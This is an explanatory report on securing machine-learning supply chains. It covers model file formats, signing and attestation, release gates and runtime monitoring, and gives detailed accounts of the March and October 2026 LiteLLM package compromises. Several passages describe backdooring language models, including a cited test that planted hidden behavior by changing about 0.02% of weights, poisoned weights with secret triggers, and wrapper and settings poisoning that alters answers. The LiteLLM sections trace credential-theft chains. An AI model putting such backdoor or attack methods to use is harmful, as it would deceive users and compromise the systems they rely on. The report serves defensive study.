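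Some formats are designed to store a complete model safely, without pickle. Digregorio and colleagues tested two of them, Skops and Keras's format with its "safe mode" on, and found six ways to run code from a model file. In one, Keras ignored the safe-mode setting without warning when it loaded an older type of file. Google's security team told the researchers that it "won't treat Keras safe_mode as a security boundary", although Keras's developers later extended the setting to the older files.

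Less flexible formats tend to be safer. If Acme's churn model uses XGBoost, a library for building models from decision trees, Acme can save it as JSON, a plain-text format, with no executable code. The library already defines the model's structure, so Acme does not have to fetch separate model code. One risk is that XGBoost's documentation recommends pickle for some distributed training, where a team also needs to save the training settings.

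None of these formats shows whether the weights are the right ones. *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (2026) describes a test in which changing about 0.02% of a model's weights was enough to add hidden behavior. An attacker could replace Acme's model with one that overlooks certain customers, without running any code during loading. A digest comparison would catch that swap as well, so Acme still needs the comparison after it stops using pickles.

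## Signing models and recording how they were made

Acme's digest comparison works because its training and deployment steps can both reach a record that an attacker cannot change. A customer who downloads the model cannot access that record, so they need another way to find out which digest is right. A signature provides one, because anyone can check it with the publisher's public key.

The main standard for signing models comes from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format that covers all of a model's files with one signature.

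### From files to a signed list

A model is usually a folder of files. Suppose Acme's churn model has three: the decision trees, a settings file and a script that formats predictions. Signing and checking them takes five steps:

1. The signing tool computes a digest of each file. It can also hash a very large file in pieces.
2. It lists the file names and digests in a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest and saves the signature as a separate file, leaving the model's own files unchanged.
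4. If Acme uses Sigstore, an open-source signing service, the tool also records the signature in a public log.
5. Before loading the model, the deployment step checks the signature, recomputes the digests of the files it downloaded and compares them with the manifest.

Because the signature covers the whole list, an attacker cannot combine Acme's current trees with an older settings file, even if Acme once signed that file as part of another model. As with HMAC tags, the deployment step must still check that the model is the intended version, because an attacker could put back a complete older model with its valid signature.

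Sigstore removes the need to guard a long-term private key. AWS's SageMaker library used shared keys and failed to guard them. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, a person or an automated job proves its identity and receives a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate go into a log that accepts additions but no changes, so others can still check the signature after the certificate expires. Acme can also find signatures it did not make, but only if someone searches the log for them.

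Anyone checking a Sigstore signature has to specify the signer identity they expect, because attackers can get certificates for their own accounts. A valid signature from an unknown account therefore provides very little assurance.

An automated job's identity can also be too broad. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) shows that a GitHub identity includes the workflow file and branch, but a Google Cloud identity is only the service account. If several Vertex AI jobs share an account, malicious code in any of them could sign a model as if it were the release job. *model-signing* does not list AWS among the platforms for automated signing, so Acme would have to use its own key on SageMaker or sign from a supported CI/CD system.

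### Versions, users and cost

The newest version listed in Sigstore's *Releases* is 1.1.1, from October 2025. The developers called version 1.0 the first stable release, but the package's listing still labels 1.1.1 as alpha. Version 1.0 had a bug: when verification failed, the command-line tool could also report that it had passed and exit with a success code. A pipeline relying on the exit code would then have deployed a tampered model. Version 1.0.1 fixed the bug. A team can guard against similar bugs by running its release check on a deliberately altered model after each upgrade.

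Version 1.1.0 added an option to ignore files that are in the model's folder but not in the manifest. The option is useful for notes and temporary files, but it could let an attacker add an inference.py script to a signed model without invalidating the signature. In Aqua Security's SageMaker test, a script with that name was enough to run the attacker's code.

NVIDIA has used the format since March 2025 to sign every model it publishes in its NGC catalog, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. Users who follow NVIDIA's instructions download the certificate for checking signatures from the same service as the model. An attacker who controlled that service could replace both the model and the certificate, so keeping a trusted copy of the certificate is safer than downloading it each time.

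IBM signs all the Granite 4.0 models it releases on Hugging Face, according to its *Granite 4 bets big on small models*. IBM's *Signature verification* calls the feature experimental and warns of breaking changes. Red Hat also offers the tool only as a technology preview. PyPI (2026) lists the tool at version 1.0.1 in April 2026.

Kaggle, Google's site for sharing datasets and models, has tried a prototype that automatically signs each model under the uploader's identity during upload (OpenSSF, *Case Study*, 2025). Uploaders don't have to do anything, but if someone swaps the model before the upload, Kaggle signs the replacement. Signing at the end of training closes that gap.

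Reading and hashing the files takes most of the time. As a rough guide, *Modelstamp* (2026), a separate tool that checks SHA-256 digests before loading, reports a median benchmark time of 0.032 seconds for a 10 MiB file and 3.334 seconds for 1 GiB, or roughly 310 MiB per second. At that speed, checking the 131 GB Llama 3.1 model in NVIDIA's catalog would take about seven minutes, which may be acceptable when a server starts but not before every prediction. For a small model like Acme's, the delay is negligible.

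Teams repeatedly convert and adjust large models. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out that each change requires hashing and signing the model again, and argues that doing this on CPUs at every stage is impractical.

### Recording inputs as well as outputs

To record which data a model learned from, a team needs an attestation, a signed statement of how an artifact was made, because a signature on the model does not identify that data. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026) distinguishes claims about a model's digest, the process and inputs that produced the model, and the model's properties, such as a test score. The OpenSSF format handles the digest. Maruseac and colleagues left training-data sources and similar details for later versions.

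In-toto is an open framework for recording the steps that produce software. An in-toto statement has a subject, which lists files by name and digest, and a predicate, which contains the claim about them. The OpenSSF signature is an in-toto statement whose subject is the list of model files. An attestation for a training job can use the same structure and add the digests of the dataset, the script and the container image.

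SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades how well a build process protects records of how software was built. At build level 1, a record of the build exists. At level 2, a hosted build service creates and signs the record. Level 3 also requires the service to isolate builds from one another and keep the signing key away from the code it is building. Protecting the key matters for machine learning because a training job may load dozens of libraries, and a malicious one could use any key the job can access.

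### A release gate that rejects the wrong dataset

Suppose Acme adds attestations to a pipeline with three steps: data preparation, training and release. The service that runs the first two steps writes and signs a record of each. One night, an attacker with write access to the feature bucket replaces the features after data preparation has finished. The records then look like this, with each digest cut to four characters:

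| | Data preparation | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Input | customer records, 5b1e | features, e07a |
| Code | preparation script, 77c0 | container image, d214 |
| Output | features, 9c41 | model, 3fd2 |

Before releasing the model, a program called the release gate makes four checks:

1. Do both records have valid signatures from the expected identities? Yes.
2. Does the digest of the model match the training record? Yes, both are 3fd2.
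3. Do the script and the image match the versions that Acme reviewed? Yes.
4. Did training use the features that data preparation produced? No. Data preparation produced 9c41, but training used e07a.

The gate rejects the model. A signature on the model alone would have passed, because nobody changed the model after training. The mismatch does not prove an attack, however. If data preparation finished late, the training job might have used the previous night's features. Someone at Acme needs to compare the two feature files to find out what happened.

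The fourth check is reliable only if the service hashes the same copy of the features it gives to the training code. The training code should not write the record itself, because compromised code could train on altered features and still report 9c41.

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes a broader gate for large language models. Training records would cover the data, code, software versions, settings and hardware. Release records would cover the file format, any embedded code, security scan results and the permissions the model needs, including network access. The gate can allow a model, block it, or quarantine it until someone supplies the missing evidence. In the paper's example, a team downloads a model from a public site in a format that can run code. The gate quarantines the model because it has no signing identity. If the team then loads it in an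 isolated environment and the model starts unexpected programs or network connections, the gate can block it.

The quarantine option is useful because most public models lack complete records, and a gate that blocked them all would soon have many exceptions. But Tan and colleagues have only a design so far. In a later paper, they plan to measure how often at least one of the gate's rules responds to each step of an attack. They also plan to count false alarms on harmless models, which will be just as important because a gate that flagged everything would score perfectly on the first measure.

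### Checking models and data on the GPU

Training data can change after a gate has approved it, so a team may want to check the data again as the job reads it. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) presents a system that does this on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of the computation in training. Checking files on an ordinary processor was too slow for its purpose, since GPT2-XL, a language model with 1.6 billion parameters, took up to 26 seconds to hash.

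Standard SHA-256 works through a file in order, so a GPU's thousands of parallel units don't help much. One of Sentry's methods splits a model into blocks of 8,192 bytes and hashes them simultaneously. It then hashes the digests in pairs until one remains, forming a Merkle tree. GPT2-XL has about a million blocks, so this takes about 20 rounds of pairing.

Datasets need a different method because training jobs usually shuffle their data, and changing the order of the blocks changes a Merkle tree's result. Sentry instead adds up the digests of the individual examples:

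D = (h(x₁) + h(x₂) + … + h(xₙ)) mod q

Here h(x) is the digest of one example, and "mod q" means keeping the remainder after dividing by q. If three digests were 7, 12 and 5 and q were 16, the total would be 24 mod 16 = 8, regardless of the order in which they were added. Sentry does this with much longer digests and keeps a separate total for each data supplier.

Gan and Ghodsi compared Sentry with Sigstore's approach on a 64-core processor. Sentry's fastest method generally hashed models 11 to 269 times as fast, with the largest gain for GPT2-XL using SHA3, a newer hash function. With SHA-256, for which ordinary processors have special instructions, it was at most about 30 times as fast on the main test machine. In a test on images in batches of 32, Sentry cut authentication's share of the data pipeline's running time from 41% on the ordinary processor to 13%. For text, the share fell from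 76% to 5%.

These results suggest that frequent checks are practical, although GPT2-XL is tiny by 2026 standards. The checks also run too late to prevent some harm. Sentry can compare a dataset's total with the signed one only after the job has read every example. By then the model has trained on any altered data, and the team would have to discard it. Sentry also hashes a model's weights only once they are in the GPU's memory, which is too late to stop code hidden in a pickle from running.

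Gan and Ghodsi assume that the people who sign and verify the data have secure systems. Sentry is therefore designed to detect changes made between signing and verification, not a dataset that was already poisoned when its supplier signed it.

### Harmful files beside unchanged weights

A deployed model also depends on wrapper scripts, which build its prompts and format its answers, and on the settings files that control those scripts. In *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) changed the answers users saw without altering the model's weights. They modified a wrapper and its settings file so that the wrapper added text to the model's answers when hidden values in the two files matched. Someone who inspected only one of the files could easily miss the connection.

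Tests of the method covered fifteen language and vision-language models, using harmless additions such as a banner or disclaimer. For the five models in the main comparison, the added behavior succeeded in 91% to 100% of cases without defenses. When the weights were signed but the wrapper and settings were not, it still succeeded in 75% to 82% of cases.

Arif and colleagues attribute rates below 100% to how the tests displayed, parsed or filtered the answers. Signing the weights does not explain that fall, since it has no effect on a wrapper that nobody checks. They say that signing the whole bundle blocks the attack "by construction". This follows because changing either file would break the signature. The experiment relies on a secret key being present where the wrapper runs, which a stranger who only uploads a model would find hard to arrange. The attack works without the key, but is then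 easier to spot.

For Acme, this means signing the formatting script and settings along with the decision trees. If the script is in a separate container image, the release gate has to check that image too.

Converting a signed model produces new files that the original signature does not cover. This happens, for example, in quantization, which stores weights at lower precision to save memory. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) is about this problem in language models. A team can deal with it by verifying the original, converting it in a controlled step, and signing a record that contains the digests of both versions.

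### A malicious release from the real workflow

A valid signature proves that someone who controlled the expected key or identity signed a list of files, and that those files have not changed since. The files may still be harmful, and the signer may not have been the rightful owner of the key or identity.

In December 2024, attackers published malicious versions of Ultralytics, a popular Python library for computer vision. According to PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024), the first malicious releases came through the project's real publishing workflow on GitHub. The attackers had targeted a cache, a store of files that the workflow reused between builds. The attestations accurately showed that the project's own workflow had published the packages, so anyone who checked only the publisher's identity would have accepted them.

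The attackers then published a second round of releases with an old PyPI access token that the project had never revoked. These releases had no attestations and no matching activity in the source repository. An installer that required attestations could have rejected them, but PyPI's analysis describes such checks as something for tools to adopt in the future.

The records still greatly narrowed the search for investigators, because they showed that the first malicious code had to be either in the source repository or added during the build. HiddenLayer, an AI-security company that helped write the OpenSSF format, points out that the malicious software in the SolarWinds attack went unnoticed for months partly because it had a valid signature. It recommends scanning even signed models.

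### Isolated builders and separate approval

Isolated builds would have addressed the weakness behind Ultralytics' first malicious releases. If each release build starts on a clean machine and uses no shared cache, code from an earlier or less trusted job cannot enter through the machine or the cache. In its analysis, PyPI advises projects to avoid shared caches when building releases and to specify the digests of the packages they use. These measures don't help if the malicious code is already in the reviewed script or an approved package, because an isolated builder will still include it in the release.

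Separate approval stops an attacker who controls one step from releasing a model on their own. Acme could require two signatures on the same model digest, one from the training service and one from a person or evaluation job with a different identity. The approver should check evidence that the training step did not produce, such as results on test data that the step cannot read, since approval based only on a valid training signature adds little protection.

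Every system that accepts releases must also enforce the approval rule. The second round of the Ultralytics attack used a leftover token that bypassed the publishing workflow, so an approval stage inside that workflow would not have stopped it. PyPI found a similar weakness in its own settings, although it played no part in this attack. A project can run its publishing job in a protected GitHub environment, but PyPI does not warn the project if its PyPI configuration fails to require that environment. Acme should let only the release gate write to the bucket that production servers read, and delete any older credentials that can write to it.

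### Running a model before trusting it

Behavioral analysis looks for harm directly. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2026) introduces MOAT, a system that runs a model and monitors its requests to the operating system. Loading a model or making a prediction normally involves a small, predictable set of actions, so MOAT treats it as suspicious if, for instance, a model opens a network connection while loading from a local file.

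The researchers built the lists of expected actions from 600 models they generated themselves and about 1,000 from Hugging Face, and checked each entry by hand. The lists for different frameworks and stages had 4 to 21 entries. They then tested MOAT on 77,974 Hugging Face models, 31 demonstration attacks and 334 models from an earlier study, and observed no missed attacks or false alarms. They cite a false-alarm rate above 20% for PickleBall, a restricted loader. Monitoring added at most a few seconds on average in their timing tests.

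This is strong evidence that MOAT can catch models that attack the machine running them, including by methods that file scanners don't recognize. The result for the public models is less certain than it appears from the count, because nobody has a complete list of the malicious ones. An attack that waits for a particular date or input could stay inactive during the test.

MOAT does not check for poisoned weights. A model that ignores certain customers or gives a wrong answer to a secret phrase makes the same operating system requests as an unpoisoned one. Ordinary accuracy tests may also miss the poisoning if the trigger is rare.

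### How far anyone can repeat the training

An outsider can sometimes check ordinary software by rebuilding it. If the same source code and build environment always produce an identical file, a different digest reveals tampering. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) explain in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* why this check fails for trained models. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of additions can affect the result. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A GPU may add numbers in a different order each time, and the differences grow over millions of training steps.

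Two uncompromised training runs can produce models with different digests, so a mismatch with a clean run doesn't prove that a model was tampered with. If an attacker compromises the training machines and plants hidden behavior in a model, the model can still have valid attestations. Cesarano and Monperrus conclude that in-toto and SLSA move the problem instead of solving it, because users have to trust whoever makes the attestation.

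They suggest repeating the parts of the pipeline that give identical results each time, such as data preparation, file conversion and quantization. Acme could have a second, separately controlled machine rerun data preparation and compare the feature digests. That would catch a compromised preparation step that signed its own altered output, which the release gate would otherwise accept. Training would then be the only step that Acme has to trust without checking.

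For that step, Cesarano and Monperrus discuss two partial checks. A team can train the model several times to measure how much the results normally vary, then see whether the suspect model falls within that range. This comparison might miss hidden behavior that affects only a few inputs. The team can also train on hardware that isolates the job and signs a record of what it ran. Neither method yet works at the scale of the largest training runs.

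Acme may not face the same difficulty, because its churn model consists of decision trees and is small enough to train on one ordinary processor. With fixed software versions and a fixed random seed, two runs may well produce identical files. Acme can test this by training the model twice on the same features. If the digests match consistently, a second machine can check the training step as well.

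## The LiteLLM compromises of March and October 2026

Acme's release gate can confirm that a training job used the container image Acme reviewed. But most of the code in such an image comes from packages that other people write, and an attacker who alters a popular package can reach thousands of companies. In 2026, attackers did this twice to LiteLLM, a package for calling AI models. In March, they stole the token that LiteLLM used to publish its releases. In October, an attacker used LiteLLM's release pipeline to build, sign and publish a malicious version.

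### Why machines running LiteLLM hold valuable keys

Wiz's *Three's a Crowd* (2026) describes LiteLLM as an open-source Python library and proxy server that converts requests for more than 100 language models into the format OpenAI uses. A programmer can import the library into a script, or a company can run the proxy as a central server that passes requests to model providers. Wiz, a cloud-security company owned by Google, found LiteLLM in 36% of the cloud environments in its data. According to *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, on Mozilla.ai's blog, the package gets more than 95 million downloads a month.

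Each provider gives its customers an API key, which works like a password and identifies the account to bill. A proxy needs the keys for every provider the company uses, and often cloud credentials too. Trend Micro's *Your AI Gateway Was a Backdoor* argues that holding all these credentials in one place makes AI proxies especially valuable to attackers who compromise the software the proxies depend on.

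The library can be just as dangerous inside a pipeline job. If Acme's evaluation step used LiteLLM to ask a language model to grade its reports, malicious code in the package would have the step's permissions and could read any keys in its environment variables.

In September, *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) reported on a scan of roughly 3,000 LiteLLM proxies that anyone on the internet could reach. Nearly one in ten accepted a default master key or required no login at all. Wiz's researchers also found a flaw that let an arbitrary token start a valid session, and another that let a logged-in user run code with full control of the machine. Attackers could therefore sometimes get at a proxy's keys without altering the package, though LiteLLM's accounts of the two compromises don't mention these flaws.

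### March: from a security scanner to PyPI

Trivy is Aqua Security's open-source scanner for known vulnerabilities in code and container images. LiteLLM ran it as a step in its build. A scanner only needs to read the files it checks, but this one could also read the token for publishing LiteLLM on PyPI.

On March 19, a criminal group called TeamPCP used an automated account belonging to the Trivy project to publish a malicious version of Trivy, 0.69.4. According to BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM*, the group also changed 75 of the 76 tags of trivy-action, a component that runs Trivy in GitHub workflows. Tags are movable version labels, so a workflow could start running the attackers' code even though it still requested the same version as before.

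Xygeni's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* reports that LiteLLM's build did not specify a version of Trivy, and that the malicious copy sent out the PyPI token. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) also traces the malicious releases to a token exposed through Trivy. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), however, says that LiteLLM believed the compromise began with Trivy, and that a maintainer's PyPI account may have been compromised.

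Security companies describe the attack route differently. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* traces the attack to the GitHub component trivy-action. BoostSecurity credits the researcher Rami McCarthy with connecting the attack to LiteLLM's pipeline on CircleCI, a separate build service. Both accounts lead to the same stolen token, but which precautions would have worked depends on the route.

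The attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 to PyPI at 10:39 UTC on March 24, and version 1.82.8 followed 13 minutes later. They uploaded both directly, without using LiteLLM's release process or changing its source repository. The malicious code was only in the published packages, so reviewing the source code on GitHub would not have revealed it.

Version 1.82.7 contained malicious code hidden in a proxy server file. Version 1.82.8 also added a start-up file that Python reads every time it runs, so the malware could run even if nobody used LiteLLM. According to LiteLLM, the malware looked for environment variables, SSH keys (used to log in to other machines), cloud credentials, database passwords and Kubernetes tokens. It then encrypted what it found and sent it to an unaffiliated domain with "litellm" in its name. Snyk also found a persistent backdoor and a worm that could spread through a Kubernetes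 cluster.

LiteLLM was one target in a longer campaign. Datadog Security Labs reports that TeamPCP had already attacked Trivy, npm (the registry for JavaScript packages), Aqua Security's internal GitHub and the security company Checkmarx. Three days after LiteLLM, it compromised telnyx, a Python package for telephone services.

### How long the March versions were available

Reports differ on how long the two versions were available on PyPI. LiteLLM says PyPI quarantined them after about 40 minutes. Snyk puts the quarantine at about 13:38 UTC, roughly three hours after the first upload. Sonatype's *Compromised litellm PyPI Package Delivers Multi-Stage Credential Stealer* gives at least two hours. Xygeni gives about five and a half hours, but counts until PyPI removed the files at around 16:00. Dholakia and Jaff, in *Security Townhall Updates*, also say the files were gone by 16:00.

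Some of this disagreement comes from measuring different events, since a quarantine blocks new installations before anyone deletes the files. This difference doesn't explain why LiteLLM and Snyk disagree by more than two hours about the quarantine. Three hours is more likely than 40 minutes, because Snyk gives a specific time and Sonatype's estimate also contradicts the shorter figure.

A company investigating its own exposure should use the longest window. LiteLLM's advice does this, covering anyone who installed or upgraded the package between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC. However, the scripts in the same notice for searching build logs have a preset window that ends at 12:44. LiteLLM tells users to adjust the window to cover March 24, but a team that changed only the date would miss more than three hours of possible installations.

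CryptoSlate's *Hackers sneak crypto wallet-stealing code into a popular AI tool that runs* reports 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. If the versions were available for three hours, the total was probably higher. The number of victims could be lower than the number of downloads, because one company's build system may download a package hundreds of times a day. It could also be higher, because a single download can end up in a container image that runs on many machines.

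Many of those affected had probably installed LiteLLM only as a dependency of another package. CryptoSlate reports that 2,337 other packages on PyPI depended on it, and that 88% of them had version requirements that allowed the malicious versions. Installing any of these roughly 2,060 packages while those versions were available could have brought in the malware.

### What the March attacks exposed

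Mercor, a contractor that supplies AI companies with training data, said the LiteLLM compromise had affected it. Attackers claimed to have taken 4 TB of Mercor's data. The company's statement is good evidence that it was affected, but it did not confirm the amount, which the attackers had a reason to exaggerate.

The European Commission lost data through Trivy rather than LiteLLM. The evidence for this is stronger than for most claims about the campaign because it comes from CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, and not from the attackers or a security vendor. Searching for LiteLLM alone was not enough to rule out stolen credentials, since an organization that had never installed it could still have lost them if it ran Trivy while the malicious version was in circulation.

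In August, a report by the security company CloudSEK estimated the total damage and, according to G DATA (2026), first revealed which companies the March attack had affected. In *Forty Minutes, Five Months, 2,500 Companies*, paddo (2026) writes that CloudSEK reconstructed its figures of more than 2,500 organizations and around 434,000 build pipelines from stolen data the attackers had left in public.

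Press coverage described these figures very differently. *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro, 2026) says the releases "may have exposed" those organizations' credentials. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026) says the attack affected them. TechRadar's *Massive supply-chain attack sees terabytes of data belonging to some of the* reports in its headline that terabytes of their data had leaked online.

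Ofonagoro's wording fits the evidence best. A company named in the stolen data has good reason to replace its keys, but being named doesn't show that the keys still worked or that anyone used them to enter the company's systems. The pipeline count, which averages about 170 per organization, is also hard to interpret. It would be less surprising if it included repeated runs of the same pipeline.

G DATA warns that criminals may wait before using stolen credentials, so when a company learned of its exposure in August, after the five-month delay, criminals could still have held working keys.

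### October: from an unrevoked key to the release pipeline

LiteLLM rebuilt its release process after the March compromise. It announced that security scans would run in isolated environments and that testing and release would use separate repositories. It also adopted Trusted Publishing, a PyPI feature that gives an approved workflow a temporary token for each release, so the project no longer had a long-lived publishing token that a malicious scanner could steal.

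The October attack began in another system, the LiteLLM Agent Platform, which runs AI agents that write code and propose changes on GitHub. LiteLLM's founders, Dholakia and Jaffer, had introduced the platform in *May Townhall Updates* as their "biggest bet yet". Wang (2026) gives the company's final account of the attack in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*.

On May 27, LiteLLM accidentally published a configuration file in a public repository. The file contained the master key for one of the company's own Agent Platform deployments. LiteLLM quickly noticed, removed the file and identified the exposed keys to revoke, but it never revoked the master key. Anyone who had copied the file before its removal could therefore still use that key.

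An attacker used the key on October 10, 136 days after the leak. From then on, each credential led to the next.

| Credential | Where the attacker found it | What it allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Platform master key | Public GitHub repository | Access to the platform and its stored credentials |
| GitHub token of the organization's owner | Agent Platform | Changes to any LiteLLM repository and its restrictions |
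| GitHub tokens of two engineers | Secrets available to automated builds | Starting and approving a release |

The agents needed a GitHub token to propose code changes. LiteLLM had given the platform an unrestricted token from the personal account of its GitHub organization's owner. GitHub normally asks owners to confirm their identity again before sensitive changes, but Wang explains that this kind of token bypasses that check because the owner had already completed two-factor login when GitHub issued it.

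The attacker then added workflows to branches, which are separate working copies of the code, in LiteLLM's internal repositories. These workflows collected the secrets available to LiteLLM's builds, including the two engineers' tokens. Zanki (2026), in *New Evidence Shows LiteLLM Secret-Stealing Workflows Ran 11 Days Before Supply Chain*, independently found that such workflows had run 11 days before the malicious release, which matches Wang's date. An alert about unfamiliar workflows could have exposed the attacker during those 11 days.

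To publish malware, the attacker needed the release repository to fetch LiteLLM's code from a malicious repository. They first proposed this as an ordinary change, but could not get it approved because few people could approve changes there. They then used the owner's token to disable the restrictions and made the change directly.

### The release rule that LiteLLM had relaxed

A release still needed approval. Normally, an authorized engineer started it and a special account, which worked only on a physical device in LiteLLM's office, approved it. Earlier that week, LiteLLM had relaxed the rule to publish releases and bug fixes more often, so any engineer could start a release and any other engineer could approve it. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with the other.

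The relaxed rule made the attack easier, but keeping the old one might not have prevented it. Wang points out that the attacker could have used the owner's token to relax or remove the rule. Wang believes the attacker preferred the engineers' tokens because changing the rule would have left conspicuous entries in the audit log.

This explanation is plausible, although the attacker had already accepted that risk by disabling the release repository's restrictions, and LiteLLM did not react in time to stop the release. A second suspicious entry might have caught someone's attention, but the response to the first gives little reason to expect it.

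Before LiteLLM had finished investigating, *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reported that the attacker had used stolen GitHub tokens. In its own early report, LiteLLM said the attacker had to defeat "multiple independent security controls". Wang's later account shows that the controls were not very independent, because one owner's token gave access to both engineers' tokens and could override the repository's restrictions and the approval rule.

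### What version 1.107.0 did

LiteLLM's pipeline published version 1.107.0 at about 11:40 UTC on October 21. LiteLLM became aware of it shortly before 13:00, and the release was frozen on PyPI by 13:23. Removing the container images took until 14:20 because LiteLLM first had to wake the people with access to the registry. *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives almost identical times, so the timing of the October compromise is much better established than that of the March one.

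In March, LiteLLM's official container image was safe because it specified exact versions of its dependencies. In October, the official images were malicious too. Cornelißen reports that the labels "latest", "main-latest" and "main-stable" all pointed to infected images. After March, LiteLLM added release labels that nobody could move to a different image, but a label such as "latest" has to move with every release. A server that fetched "main-stable" whenever it restarted could have installed the malware without anyone deciding to upgrade.

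*Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (Singh, 2026) reports that the stealer and the backdoor both ran every time Python started. According to Cornelißen, the malware took cloud credentials, build secrets, saved browser passwords and the providers' API keys in the LiteLLM proxy's database. On cloud machines, it also requested the credentials of the machine's role from the metadata service. A team that had kept long-term keys out of its jobs could therefore still lose temporary credentials.

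*Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports Wiz's figure of about 49,000 downloads. Wiz also found that the attacker was testing stolen AWS credentials within about four and a half hours of the upload to see which of Amazon's AI models the accounts could use. This fits LLMjacking, in which thieves run AI models on someone else's account and leave the owner with the bill.

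The first tests of the keys took place at around 16:10 UTC, less than three hours after the PyPI release was frozen. Companies that waited until the next morning to replace their keys were probably too late. The tests don't prove that data was stolen, though, and by October 26 no organization had publicly confirmed a breach linked to the release.

LiteLLM responded by removing every account from its GitHub organization except one it was confident the attacker had not touched. It also began revoking every token for its internal systems and suppliers, including those it had no specific reason to suspect. Martin reports that Australian police have charged two men they allege belong to TeamPCP, the group behind the March attack. The October attacker remains unidentified.

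### Which controls would have broken each chain

Most of the obvious controls would have stopped only one of the two attacks.

| Control | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM pins Trivy to an exact digest | Prevents the theft of the publishing token | No effect |
| Users pin LiteLLM to a version they have checked | Protects them | Protects them |
| Scanning steps have no access to publishing secrets | Prevents the theft of the token | Already in place, but the attacker took another route |
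| Publishing tokens expire quickly | Probably prevents the direct upload | Already in place, but the real pipeline received a valid token |
| The agent platform has a narrow token | No effect | Prevents the attacker from gaining owner access |
| A separate device approves each release | No effect on a direct upload | Prevents the release unless the attacker disables the rule |

Pinning a dependency means specifying exactly which version a step may use. If LiteLLM ran Trivy through the GitHub component, as Snyk reports, pinning by tag would almost certainly not have protected it, because the attackers had changed nearly all the tags. If LiteLLM installed the Trivy program directly on CircleCI, pinning an older version number would probably have worked. Pinning to a digest recorded before March 19 would have worked in both cases, because a digest identifies the code rather than its label. Both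 the component and the scanner need to be pinned by digest, since the component may download the scanner.

Users could have protected themselves from both attacks by pinning LiteLLM, even when another package installed it as a dependency, though they would still have had to choose new versions carefully. The malicious releases were gone from PyPI within six hours each time, so a team that waited a day before adopting any new version would have avoided them. Waiting works only because other people install new releases sooner and notice problems, and it also delays urgent security fixes.

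Leaving a pin unchanged for too long creates a different risk. In March, LiteLLM suggested version 1.82.6 as a safe choice. It later announced a flaw in how the proxy checked API keys, which affected versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6. Teams that stayed on 1.82.6 avoided the malware but kept the flaw. A pin therefore needs an owner who reviews it regularly.

Keeping secrets away from scanners would have been the simplest way to stop the March attack, and would have worked even if LiteLLM had run the malicious version of Trivy. A scanner doesn't publish anything, so LiteLLM could have removed its access to the publishing token without affecting the scan. This is the same principle as giving each pipeline step its own role. Trivy could still have stolen anything else its step could read.

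In October, separating testing from release slowed the attacker down, because the release repository's reviewers never approved the first attempt to change that repository. The weak point was the secrets available to ordinary builds, which included two engineers' personal tokens. Without those tokens, the attacker would have had to forge the approval with the owner's token or change the rule.

**Short-lived publishing tokens.** The attackers uploaded LiteLLM's malicious versions five days after they altered Trivy. A token that expired within minutes would probably have been useless by then. A malicious scanner running in the same job could still have used a fresh token immediately, so short-lived tokens work best when the publishing job runs no scanners or tests.

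They made no difference in October because the attacker did not need to steal a token. PyPI issued a valid token to the workflow it was configured to trust, and that workflow published what the attacker had caused it to fetch. The Ultralytics attackers had used both methods, stealing a token and misusing the publishing workflow.

**Narrow tokens for agents.** The Agent Platform only had to propose code changes. LiteLLM could have given it a separate service account that could add branches and open proposals in a few repositories, but not approve changes or edit restrictions. The leaked master key would then have exposed those repositories instead of the entire organization.

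Even a token like this could be risky if builds run automatically on new branches. The attacker stole the engineers' tokens by adding workflows to branches, which is close to what a coding agent does when it proposes a change. LiteLLM would also have had to stop the agents' token from changing workflow files, or withhold secrets from builds of unreviewed branches.

LiteLLM began signing its container images after March, but in October the pipeline signed the malicious release like any other. LiteLLM replaced its signing key on October 23 and switched in November to signing without a stored key. This makes the key harder to steal, but it would not have stopped an attacker who controlled the pipeline. An attestation listing the source repository might have helped, because the malicious release came from an unfamiliar one, but users would have needed a tool that checked the repository and rejected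 releases from any they didn't expect.

**Approval from a separate device** is a strong control against an attacker who has only engineers' credentials, because that attacker cannot press a button on a device in a locked office. At LiteLLM, however, the owner's GitHub account could change the rule that required the device. The company had also shown that it would suspend the rule when it needed to release faster, which is when people have the least time to examine each release.

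A stronger design would enforce the approval somewhere GitHub owners cannot change. If Acme ran its release gate in a separate AWS account and kept the approver's signing key on a separate device, an attacker who took over its GitHub organization could propose a malicious model but could not approve it or turn off the check.

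## The Hugging Face dataset-processing breach of July 2026

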